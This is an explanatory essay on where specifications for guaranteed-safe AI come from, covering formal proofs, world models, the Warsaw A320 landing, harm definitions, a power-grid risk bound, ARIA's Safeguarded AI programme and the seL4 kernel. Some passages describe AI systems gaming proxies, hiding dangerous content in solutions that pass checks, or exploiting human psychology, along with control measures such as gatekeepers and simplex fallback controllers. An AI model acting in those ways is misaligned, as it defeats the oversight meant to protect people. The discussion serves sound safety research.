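# Where the specifications for provably safe AI come from

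## What a specification is and what a safety proof takes from it

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems that carry a mathematical guarantee of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Developers now look for dangerous behaviour mainly by testing, which can only find the failures that somebody thought to look for. The proposals rely instead on formal verification, in which engineers prove theorems about programs. Researchers have applied it to an operating-system kernel (seL4), a compiler (CompCert) and several cryptographic libraries. Every such proof compares a system with a specification, which is a statement of what the system should do. If the specification is wrong, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is correct.

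### Specifications, programs and proofs

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. A formal language, such as predicate logic, has exact rules of grammar and meaning, so a computer can process its sentences and two readers cannot interpret them differently. The implementation is the program or system that should meet the specification. For a single piece of code, the specification usually consists of a precondition, which states what must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which states what the code guarantees afterward if the precondition was met.

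Take a routine that sorts a list of numbers. A first attempt at the postcondition might be that the output is in order, each entry less than or equal to the next. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this, because an empty list has no entries out of order. One could add that the output must be as long as the input, but then a program may return the first entry over and over. One could also add that the two lists must contain the same values. A program that turns 3, 3, 5 into 3, 5, 5 still passes. The customer wanted a rearrangement of the input, in which every value occurs exactly as often as it did before. For an input x and an output y with n entries, the full postcondition is

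y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ, and for every value v, count(v, y) = count(v, x).

A specification is too weak if it accepts wrong behaviour, as each of the earlier attempts did, and too strong if it rejects right behaviour. If the author had written < instead of ≤, the input 3, 3 would have no acceptable output, so no program could meet the specification. An author usually discovers that a specification is too strong when the proof can't be completed. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice because it makes the proof easier.

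Preconditions can weaken a specification too. If the precondition limits the list to at most one entry, a program that returns its input unchanged is provably a correct sorting routine. Even the full postcondition above leaves out running time and memory. Unless the proof also covers termination, a program that loops forever counts as correct, since it never returns a wrong list.

Ladkin (1996), writing about accidents with computer-controlled aircraft, calls a requirements specification complete when it excludes all the behaviour that people intuitively do not want and includes all the behaviour they do want. In the vocabulary used here, such a specification is neither too weak nor too strong. Ladkin argues that there are only heuristics for completeness, no hard-and-fast test. The interesting exceptions Ladkin could think of are specifications for calculating mathematical functions. Sorting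 is an easy example because it falls under this exception, unlike a braking system.

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), which examines the fine print of formal proofs, defines a proof as a mechanised, logically sound deductive argument about a formal model of the system. "Mechanised" means that a proof checker, a program that tests each step against the rules of a logic, has accepted the argument. If the checker is sound, it does not matter whether the proof came from a guess, a month of human labour or an AI system.

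Engineers rarely get from the specification of a large system to its code in one step. They write descriptions at several levels of detail and connect them by refinement, a proof that the more abstract description permits every behaviour of the more detailed one. Suppose the sorting routine orders people by age. The specification permits either order for two people of the same age, and a given program always picks one of them, so the program refines the specification. Ladkin describes a chain that runs from requirements through design and pseudocode to C code and chip design, where each level must logically imply the one above it. Wherever the implication fails, the detailed level allows something that the abstract level forbids. The chain ends in a description of physical hardware, and logic cannot guarantee that the hardware will behave as described.

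The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. For the sorting routine, it includes the proof checker, the processor, the formal account of what each instruction in the programming language does, and the compiler, unless someone has verified it. It also includes the specification, and understanding a specification takes effort even for specialists. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a person-week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

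### World model, safety specification, verifier

For a sorting routine, the output is all that matters. With an AI system that steers a vehicle or gives medical advice, what matters is what happens afterwards, and that depends on the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore build the guarantee from three parts:

- a world model, the mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
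- a safety specification, the mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable;
- a verifier, the procedure or program that checks that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Without a world model, one can only verify relations between inputs and outputs. "The system never takes an action likely to harm a human" is a statement about outcomes, so verifying it requires a definition of harm and a model that predicts which actions cause it. The proposal sets out eight levels of how much a specification can cover, from no specification to a complete encoding of what humans want.

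The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system's effects satisfy the safety specification for all inputs and in every course of events the world model allows. A weaker guarantee puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation. An even weaker one is an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value given more computing time. All of these hold only relative to the model and the specification. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much.

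The proposal accounts for errors in the world model with a simple calculation. Suppose the specification covers n steps of operation, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe relative to the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If n is a thousand and ε is one in a million, that is 99.9 per cent. If ε is one in a thousand, it is 37 per cent. The proof is the same in both cases and does not establish ε, which has to come from measurement or expert judgement.

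One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be false. They argue that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The point about explicitness seems right. The last argument is weaker, because it shows at most that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI system, and not that people could write it down or audit it.

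### Three gaps, one of which a proof can close

Things can go wrong in three places between a person's wish and a safe outcome. The specification may fail to capture what people want, as with the empty list. The code may fail to meet the specification, which programmers ordinarily call a bug. And the world may not behave as the model describes. A proof can rule out only the second failure, and only to the extent that the trusted base is sound. It can do this because the specification and the code are both formal objects, while people's wishes and the world are not.

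Murray and van Oorschot distinguish a proof, which is deductive and concerns a model, from a claim that a real machine is secure, which is inductive and rests on observation. Their example is the row-hammer attack on computer memory. Proofs about software commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but row-hammer attacks change cells without writing to them. The proofs are still true of the model, even though the machine is insecure.

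Their second case is two lines of C that read an entry from an array after checking that the index is within bounds. Before January 2018, one could have modelled a processor and proved that this code changes only the expected parts of the data cache, the processor's fast local memory. The Spectre attack, which became public that month, exploits the fact that many modern processors run ahead of the check and change other parts of the cache as well. A better model can include that behaviour, but next year's model may need another feature that nobody has thought of yet. The proof concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions, so a reviewer knows where to look.

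### Jackson and Zave's scheme

Software engineers had trouble relating wishes, specifications and the world long before anyone proposed to verify AI systems. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed the standard way of describing this problem during the 1990s, and Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood such basic issues.

The scheme divides the world into a machine, meaning the computer and its software, and the environment in which people install it. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes three descriptions. The requirement R is a condition on the environment that the customer wishes to make true. The environment assertion E, which other authors call domain assumptions, is a condition that holds whatever the machine does. The specification S, in a narrower sense of the word than the one above, covers only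 events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as signals on a wire. The three must stand in this relation:

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S together, without any other fact about the environment.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying, so at any moment the number of entries must not exceed the number of coins. The machine has no signal for an entry. It receives one when a visitor pushes the barrier and one when a coin drops, and it can lock and unlock the mechanism. Two facts about the turnstile bridge the difference. Each entry follows a push of its own, so entries never exceed pushes, and nobody can push a locked barrier. A machine that keeps the barrier locked whenever pushes equal coins therefore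 ensures that

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins,

provided the lock closes before the next visitor pushes. A visitor who climbs over the barrier makes E false, and then R fails although the software has done everything in S.

Like the rule that a list be in order, the payment rule is too weak on its own, because a turnstile that never unlocks satisfies it. So the customer also requires that anyone who has paid be able to enter. Read literally, this requirement is too strong, because other visitors or a police cordon may block the way, and turnstile software can't do anything about either. Jackson and Zave settle on requiring that the machine not prevent people who have paid from entering.

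False assumptions can be ordinary. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a car whose handbrake should release when the driver wants to start. The controller releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens exactly when the driver presses the accelerator. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the brake would release when the driver doesn't intend to move.

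Guaranteed-safe AI fits the scheme but uses different terms. Its safety specification concerns effects on the world, so it corresponds to R, and its world model corresponds to E. The theorem then includes the assumptions about the environment, so a reviewer can read them, but they could still be false.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. Besides wheel brakes, the aircraft had ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) and reverse thrust to help it stop. Reverse thrust is catastrophic in flight, so the computers kept both systems off until they detected that the aircraft was on the ground.

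They could do this only through sensors. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the rules. The spoilers extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust depended on the shock absorbers alone. These rules are S. The requirement R is that the devices work on the runway and never in the air. Deriving R from S requires E to include the assumption that an aircraft on the runway compresses both shock absorbers or, for the spoilers, turns its wheels fast enough.

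At Warsaw that assumption failed for nine seconds. The crew had added about 20 knots because of reported windshear and had banked the aircraft against the crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg did not register contact until 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reverse thrust stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, states that the inquiry showed that the braking software operated according to its specification. The commission did not use those words, but its findings agree. It found the aircraft serviceable, and the flight recorder shows the spoilers fully out two seconds after the left leg registered contact. The specification was too strong relative to R because it ruled out braking that everyone on board needed.

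Accounts differ on which assumption was at fault. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the accident might have come from a tacit belief that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. This is false during aquaplaning, when the tyres ride on a film of water. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, agrees that aquaplaning kept the wheels from reaching the required speed, but says the rule required only one main leg to be on the ground with its wheels turning. Under the commission's wording, both sets of wheels had to turn, so a left wheel that had not yet touched down could have made the test fail even on a dry runway.

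The shock absorbers probably deserve at least as much attention as the water. Leyman estimated that the wings were still producing 51.5 tonnes of lift at 152 knots. That left 7.3 tonnes on the landing gear, but compressing both legs took 12.6 tonnes. Even a landing with the wings level would have delayed the braking sequence by about four seconds.

The case also doesn't show that the braking rules caused the accident. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, with the aircraft's design and gaps in its operations manual as contributing factors. Leyman calculated that removing just the braking delay would have let the aircraft stop with 85 metres to spare, assuming 2,830 metres were available. Removing either the aquaplaning or the speed above the limits in the airline's manual would have left a larger margin. The case is firm evidence for the narrower claim that software can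 meet its specification without meeting the requirement behind it.

Ladkin rewrote the flight crew manual's description of the A320 brakes in a formal notation, which helped identify ambiguities and omissions in the text. But determining whether a tyre will spin up on a flooded runway requires knowledge of tyres.

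## Choosing what an AI system's safety specification should say

Nobody disputed the requirement for the A320, and the trouble began when engineers had to express it through sensors. An AI system that runs a power grid or screens orders for DNA has no agreed requirement, so somebody first has to decide what the system must not cause.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a safety specification as a function φ that takes a policy π and a world model m and returns a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident. The policy is the rule by which the AI system picks its next action, given everything it has observed and done so far. The verifier computes or estimates φ(π, m), and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible set, such as all values below one in a million. People therefore have to choose both the function and the permissible set.

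### From no specification to everything humans want

The proposal ranks eight levels of specification by how much safety each would give if it worked, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything that humans might want, in all contexts). Level 6 specifications cover comprehensive safety properties that take substantial effort to express formally.

Level 0 cannot count as guaranteed-safe, since the verifier would have nothing to check. Level 7 is not necessary. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, describes the usual aim as more conservative than writing down all human preferences. The specification would list which states of the world the system may and may not enter in a particular setting. A separate specification would cover how well the system does its job.

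Engineers already write safety specifications by hand for many automatic controllers. They specify, for example, that a robot must have at least a certain probability of avoiding collisions, or that a drone must stay inside a safe region. Learning algorithms could instead infer a specification from human behaviour, though this approach has serious problems of its own. AI systems could also propose specifications, criticise them, or look for cases in which two candidates disagree. One formula can combine these sources. A person might write the rule "never come within two metres of a pedestrian" and let a neural network determine what counts as a pedestrian. The network then becomes part of the specification, so its mistakes can make the specification too weak or too strong.

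The applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest show how much of this work remains. For an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust, the original program supplies most of what the specification needs. For a medical system, the proposed specification is that it should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. For a system that designs climate interventions, it is that the climate should remain stable and the ecosystem healthy. The last two are requirements in Jackson's sense, and they are too vague to give to a verifier.

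### Specifying something easier than safety

If safety is too hard to define, a specification can use a condition that is easier to state and guarantees safety. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a conservative predicate. One candidate is that the AI system should have no incentive to influence the outside world or to find out anything about it. A conservative predicate excludes much harmless behaviour in order to exclude all harmful behaviour, so it is practical only if it still allows enough useful behaviour. Researchers have also proposed properties that make a system safer without guaranteeing safety, such as letting people interrupt it.

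A different way to simplify the task is to specify the whole system and leave its learned parts without specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues take this idea from Seshia and colleagues, who work on verifying systems that contain neural networks. Nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a cyclist, so the part of a self-driving car that recognises cyclists can't be fully specified. But the world model contains cyclists as objects with positions and speeds, so we can require that the car never hit them. Proving anything about the car still requires knowing how often the recogniser misses a cyclist, and someone has to establish that rate.

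Cars also show why a single prohibition is rarely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a specification for self-driving cars to combine rules of lawful and appropriate driving with rules against causing physical harm. Such rules conflict. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to avoid a child. In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed a format called a rulebook, which scores each possible course of events by how badly the car breaks each rule and ranks the rules by priority. If avoiding people ranks above staying in lane, then crossing the line to miss the child is better than staying in lane and hitting the child. People writing a rulebook can leave a pair of rules unranked if they haven't agreed on which matters more. A rulebook makes the trade-offs explicit, but a person still has to put the rules in order, and different countries or companies could reasonably choose different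 orders.

Tegmark and Omohundro, two of the proposal's co-authors, start at the other end, with hardware. In a 2023 paper they described a hierarchy of devices that provably meet their specifications, beginning with simple sensors, memory chips and processors and building up to larger systems. The reason for starting so low is that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware underneath, as with the row-hammer attack. The properties are narrow:

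- a machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials;
- a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens;
- AI chips that work only in a permitted place, stop after a set time, or obey a remote off switch;
- a sensor that erases its secret keys when somebody tampers with it.

None of these needs a definition of harm, because somebody has already judged what is harmful by deciding which pathogens go on the list or where the chips may operate. A proof about the synthesiser then covers only the listed pathogens, not a dangerous sequence that the list omits.

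### A formal definition of harm

For AI systems with a broader job, a list may not be enough, and the specification has to refer to harm in general. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed a definition of harm in 2022, which Dalrymple and colleagues restate in simpler form.

It rests on a causal model, a set of variables with equations that compute each variable from those that directly influence it. One can intervene in such a model by fixing a variable at a chosen value and recomputing everything downstream. This gives a simple test of causation. The event x, as opposed to the alternative x′, caused the outcome o, as opposed to o′, if o′ would have come about had x′ happened instead. The definition of harm adds a utility u for each outcome, between 0 and 1, and a default utility d, which represents what is normal in the situation. An event x causes harm if it led to an outcome o such that

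u(o) < d, and for some alternative x′ with outcome o′, u(o) < u(o′).

In words, the person ended up worse off than normal, and a different action would have led to something better.

Suppose an AI system that dispatches ambulances sends one from a distant station, and the patient survives with a permanent limp. A nearer ambulance would have meant a full recovery. Death scores 0, the limp 0.7 and full recovery 1. Since a better outcome was possible, whether the dispatch harmed the patient depends on the default, which is the score people regard as normal for this kind of emergency. If the default is 0.9, the dispatch harmed the patient. If the condition usually leaves people much worse off and the default is 0.6, the dispatch did not harm the patient, even though the system made a poor choice.

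In a disputed case, the definition turns the question of what counts as harm into a question about utilities and defaults. This doesn't settle the dispute, but it lets two people find out whether they disagree about the utilities or the defaults. Both depend on context, however, and an AI system with a broad job operates in many contexts.

The simplified test of causation also fails when a second cause is waiting. Imagine two medicine pumps with the same fault. The first gives a fatal overdose, and if it had not, the second would have done so a minute later. The patient would have died either way, so by the simple test the first pump did no harm. Philosophers have long used cases like this to show why the definition of causation has to be more complicated, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that the actual definition is. They call the definition of harm an appealing starting point but say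 that covering utilities and downstream effects in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### One specification in full

Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a British research programme, gives an example of a specification that is general enough for many AI systems: an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Written out, it could look like this:

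P(H | π, m) − P(H | π₀, m) ≤ δ

Here H is the event that a harmful outcome occurs within a certain period, π is the AI system's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and δ is the margin by which the system may raise the risk. The formula uses the world model to compare the risk when the AI system acts with the risk when it does nothing. Ordinary reward functions, which most AI researchers use to describe desirable behaviour, typically cannot express such counterfactual comparisons.

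Suppose an AI system controls the switches of a regional electricity grid, and δ is set at 0.002 for a month of operation. The figures that follow are illustrative. Somebody has to make at least five choices to turn the formula into a specification.

The people writing a specification need to decide which harmful event H refers to. Suppose H is the event that at least one person dies or needs hospital treatment because of a power cut. This leaves out lost wages, spoiled medicine that the owner can replace, and a frightening night stuck in a lift. One injury treated in hospital and a thousand deaths also both count as H, so a system could make a disaster much worse without raising the probability of H. One remedy is to write several specifications, with a smaller margin for larger disasters.

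They also need to decide whose risk counts. Suppose the region has two districts, each with a 0.010 chance of a harmful power cut in a month, and, for simplicity, that the two never have one in the same month, so the region's total risk is 0.020. The AI system lowers the risk in one district to 0.002 and raises it in the other to 0.017, for a total of 0.019. By the formula, it has made the region safer. But it would fail if the bound had to hold for each district separately, because people in the second district face 0.007 more risk than before, over three times the margin.

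The period a specification covers matters because some harm appears late. An AI system managing a power grid could get through a heatwave by running transformers hotter than their makers recommend. This may well reduce power cuts over a month, but the transformers could fail two winters later. A specification that covers one month would allow the plan, while one that covers ten years might rule it out, if anyone can model the grid that far ahead.

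The baseline of "doing nothing" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the switches stay as they are for the month, that human operators run the grid as they did before the AI system came, or that nobody runs the grid and it shuts down. Suppose the risk is 0.021 with the system, 0.020 with frozen switches, 0.012 with human operators and 0.600 with a shutdown. The system passes against frozen switches, with an excess risk of 0.001, but fails against human operators, with an excess of 0.009. It passes easily against a shutdown, as would a system twenty times as dangerous. A developer who can choose the baseline therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

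The last choice is the margin. A margin of zero permits no added risk, but it could leave the AI system unable to act, because the world model will usually contain some uncertainty about any action. A generous margin makes the guarantee weak. People have to decide how much extra risk to accept for a cheaper or more reliable supply, because this can't be calculated from the model.

Whoever writes the formula must also decide how to compare risks with and without the AI system when the right probability distribution is unknown. In the proposal, a world model may then return a set of distributions. Suppose the risk if nobody acts is 0.010 in mild weather and 0.030 in severe weather, and the risk if the AI system acts is 0.011 and 0.031. Comparing the risks under the same weather gives an excess of 0.001 in both cases. Subtracting the lowest risk without the system from the highest risk with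 it gives an excess of 0.021, and the system fails. The first method seems right for the weather, which doesn't depend on who controls the switches, but it would be wrong for something that does, such as how customers respond.

Even with all of this settled, a useless system can easily satisfy the specification. A system that does nothing has an excess of zero, just as a turnstile that never unlocks lets nobody in without paying. The proponents therefore want to specify performance separately.

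### What an error in the model does to the margin

All these probabilities come from the world model, and the bound given earlier, (1 − ε)ⁿ, also shows how long a model remains usable. With a 0.001 chance of error at each step, the bound stays above 0.99 for 10 steps and above 0.9 for 105 steps, and it falls to 0.37 at 1,000 steps.

Multiplying in this way assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. If ε only limits the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could all fall in different runs. The probability of an error-free run is then only guaranteed to be at least 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001.

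Specifications that compare a system with a baseline rely on the model to predict both risks, so errors in the two predictions can add up. Suppose that ε is one in a million and a month of grid control takes 1,000 steps, so that the chance of an error during the month is about 0.001. The true risk with the AI system might be 0.001 higher than the model predicts, and the true risk of doing nothing might be 0.001 lower. If the verifier calculates an excess risk of 0.002, the true excess could be 0.004, twice the margin. Arguing over a margin of 0.002 makes little sense unless the model is considerably more accurate than that.

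This count is pessimistic, since it treats every error in the model as a possible injury and most would be harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest keeping n small by having the operator approve the AI system for a limited time, after which it would have to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Shorter periods are also easier to verify. But each approval adds its own margin. With δ at 0.002 a month, ten years of monthly approvals allow up to 0.24 additional harmful months in expectation, a figure nobody may ever have agreed to. Short periods also miss the late damage to the transformers, unless the specification constrains the state in which the system leaves the grid.

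### Who gets to decide

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally set by collective deliberation. Regulators of other dangerous technologies sometimes express such criteria as a societal risk curve, which gives the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier, because outsiders can read them and object. In the grid example, residents of the second district could object to the way the formula adds up risk, which would be harder if the system had learned that rule implicitly in a neural network's training.

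Being able to object to a specification doesn't mean deciding what it says. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, has proposed that developers of AI systems that are strong in two of the three qualities of autonomy, generality and intelligence submit an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm. National authorities wherever people can use the system would set the permitted level of risk and would have to approve the assessment. But the developer, in writing the assessment, would presumably also write the first draft of what counts as major harm and the baseline for measuring it.

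Ben Goldhaber, who also co-wrote the original proposal, wants a specification to draw on many points of view. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host asked him whether a well-trained chatbot might already be more ethical than anything people could encode. Goldhaber answered that relying on such a chatbot would still be the wrong way to hand over decisions, since people disagree about values and a process that draws on more points of view is more likely to reach a safe answer.

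How to combine the views is itself a research question, which Ammann lists among the programme's concerns. The programme is looking for ways to let groups of affected people deliberate over acceptable risks, and for quantitative bargaining solutions, which are formulas for choosing a compromise based on each party's preferences. The best-known one, due to John Nash, selects the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains compared with having no agreement. If the two districts bargained this way over how to run the grid, the result would depend on what would happen if they failed to agree, so bargaining would not remove the problem of choosing a baseline. People may also not know their own attitude to a risk of 0.002. Ammann wants methods that can handle partial and uncertain information about preferences, but presents all of this as work still to be done.

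### ARIA's change of course

The programme, also called Safeguarded AI, belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, risky research. It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each output against a specification.

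Part of the money was for a dedicated team to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA stopped the selection of that team shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive without it. Dalrymple had also already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

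Ammann, who now directs the programme, reported in May 2026 that ARIA had moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann's second reason was that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

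As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A proof checker can verify the proofs, but no comparable program can confirm that δ should be 0.002, or that human operators are the right baseline. ARIA is therefore also paying for tools that help people write and audit specifications.

Dalrymple said ARIA turned to cybersecurity because AI is changing society sooner than expected and because results come faster in information technology. Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann gives the difficulty of specifying physical harm as a reason. Still, starting with cybersecurity avoids most of the choices in the grid example. A firewall's specification covers which messages get through, so it doesn't need to define an injury. Those choices will return in energy, transport and medical devices, which remain on Ammann's list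 for later.

### Can anyone specify safety in the open world?

Critics doubt that the later targets can be achieved. One worry is about proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for something hard to define. Suppose the grid specification uses hospital admissions as a proxy for injuries. Under ordinary management, the two rise and fall together. But an AI system that searches through millions of switching plans might find that admissions drop when the power cuts fall on remote villages, where injured people can't reach a hospital. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

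Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI system behind it is good at planning. Using the proxy only as a limit, while the system pursues something else such as low cost, helps less than it seems to, because the cheapest plans will often exploit whatever the limit fails to cover. A conservative predicate is a better defence. If a condition rules out every harmful case, no search will find a harmful plan that meets it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such conditions exist for the jobs people want AI systems to do, and whether they leave room to do those jobs.

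*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that we lack adequate specifications for the most serious threats. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a full specification of harm, and a sequence can do harm in many ways. It might encode a new virus, or someone might insert it into a human cell with gene-editing tools. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what even one new virus does to people would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes.

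The co-author argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that precision is unnecessary. To guarantee that a virus will not infect humans, it would be enough to model every pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair could interact in a way that lets the virus in. This predicate is conservative, and the author accepts that it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

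The reply answers the demand for a simulated body, since showing that a disease can't begin doesn't require predicting its course. It answers Dickson's point about the many kinds of harm less well. Checking whether a virus can enter a cell does not cover a sequence that somebody inserts into the cell with gene-editing tools, or one that codes for a poison. Each would need its own condition, and nothing guarantees that the list of conditions is complete. Modelling all those pairs of proteins reliably is also beyond current abilities, as the author says of the wider biological defence scheme that includes the test.

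Dickson's other main example is misinformation. A genuine photograph presented out of context can badly mislead people, so truth is not the right test. A chatbot's developer also cannot know whether an answer will be used in a private email or a political speech, so it is unclear whose minds the world model should include. Dalrymple and colleagues describe much the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They consider requiring only that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

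The proponents largely concede that they cannot yet formally specify safety for chatbots. In the reply, the co-author said that doing so appears intractable because natural language is such an open domain. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that guaranteed-safe AI is not a way to get a verifiably safe chatbot. Goldhaber agreed only that it cannot provide one yet, and hoped to begin with tractable fields, such as physical infrastructure and software, and expand to others as AI systems become better at building models.

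Dickson seems to have misread the proposal in writing that its supporters expect proofs of a zero failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe objected in a comment that the specification may contain probabilities of harmful outcomes, as the comparison with doing nothing does. The objection is correct about the definition, but it doesn't answer Dickson's doubts about where trustworthy probabilities would come from. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other approaches, likewise complained in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers substantially over-claim.

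The computer scientist Tom Dietterich has put the general objection most strongly. He argues that a proof of safety in an open world would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty, which is impossible. Part of the co-author's answer is to verify a more modest property. In a black-box simplex architecture, a capable but untrusted controller works alongside a simple, conservative one. The verifier looks a couple of steps ahead and checks only that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety, so nobody has to prove that the capable controller is safe. If the next steps would put the system where the simple controller couldn't recover it, the simple controller takes over before they are taken. For the grid, the specification would describe the states from which a basic, well-understood procedure can restore stable operation. Engineers can probably write such a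 specification, but it still needs a definition of the safe states to which the grid should return, and it protects only against dangers that the world model includes.

The reply also addresses an AI system that hides something dangerous in a solution that passes every check. The specification could require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or withhold it, which leaves it at most one bit of influence. Few engineering problems have exactly one correct solution, so the author suggests instead limiting how much information the choice among solutions can carry.

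According to the co-author, guaranteed-safe AI is meant for AI systems that may be too dangerous for people to deal with directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would write a specification that forbids such exploitation, and what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if these systems were confined to tasks where formal verification works. The reply gives no figure. It lists managing electrical grids, supply chains and research processes as suitable tasks, and excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over a large population.

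## Writing a specification by hand: the seL4 kernel

An operating-system kernel is much easier to specify than a power grid or a chatbot, because its surroundings are a processor and some memory, and nobody has to define harm. Even so, the people who verified the seL4 kernel changed their specification hundreds of times before they could prove that the code met it. They changed it again to prove that the kernel keeps information confidential. They finished the first proof in July 2009, and years of use since then have shown what it left out.

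### What a microkernel does

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. A fault in it can damage any program on the machine. A microkernel reduces this danger by keeping the privileged code as small as possible. Device drivers, for example, run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. The microkernel provides little more than threads (separate streams of instructions that take turns on the processor), protected regions of memory, and a way for programs to send each other messages.

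seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a token that refers to one object, such as a page of memory, and gives its holder certain rights over that object. The kernel stores these tokens itself, so programs cannot forge them, and a program without a capability to a page can neither read nor change it. The version that Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, verified had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which gives the processor its instructions directly.

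### Four descriptions of one kernel

Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, says in its *Technical Information* that English descriptions like those in a manual were too ambiguous to serve as the specification. The group also had to reconcile two ways of working. Kernel programmers start from hardware details because they want speed, while people who do proofs start from simple abstract models because complexity makes proofs hard.

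The compromise was a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics that a tool could translate the prototype into the language of Isabelle/HOL, the group's proof checker. The team connected the prototype to a hardware simulator that ran ordinary programs. Whenever a program called the kernel, the prototype computed the result. This let the designers test their ideas with real software, including part of an existing operating system, before the final kernel existed. If they had written the design directly in Isabelle, they would have had to learn a difficult tool first, and the result would have been harder to run.

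The project ended up with four descriptions of the kernel:

- the Haskell prototype, 5,700 lines, which took about two person-years including design, documentation and testing;
- the executable specification, 13,000 lines, which the translator generated from the prototype;
- the abstract specification, 4,900 lines, which the verification team wrote by hand in about four person-months;
- the C code, 8,700 lines, which programmers wrote by hand in about two person-months.

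The final proof relates the C code to the two specifications and doesn't use the prototype, so a mistake in the translation from Haskell can't make the proof unsound. The team did not ship the Haskell version because Haskell programs need supporting code much bigger than the kernel, and somebody would have had to verify that code too. Writing the C by hand also let the team tune it for speed.

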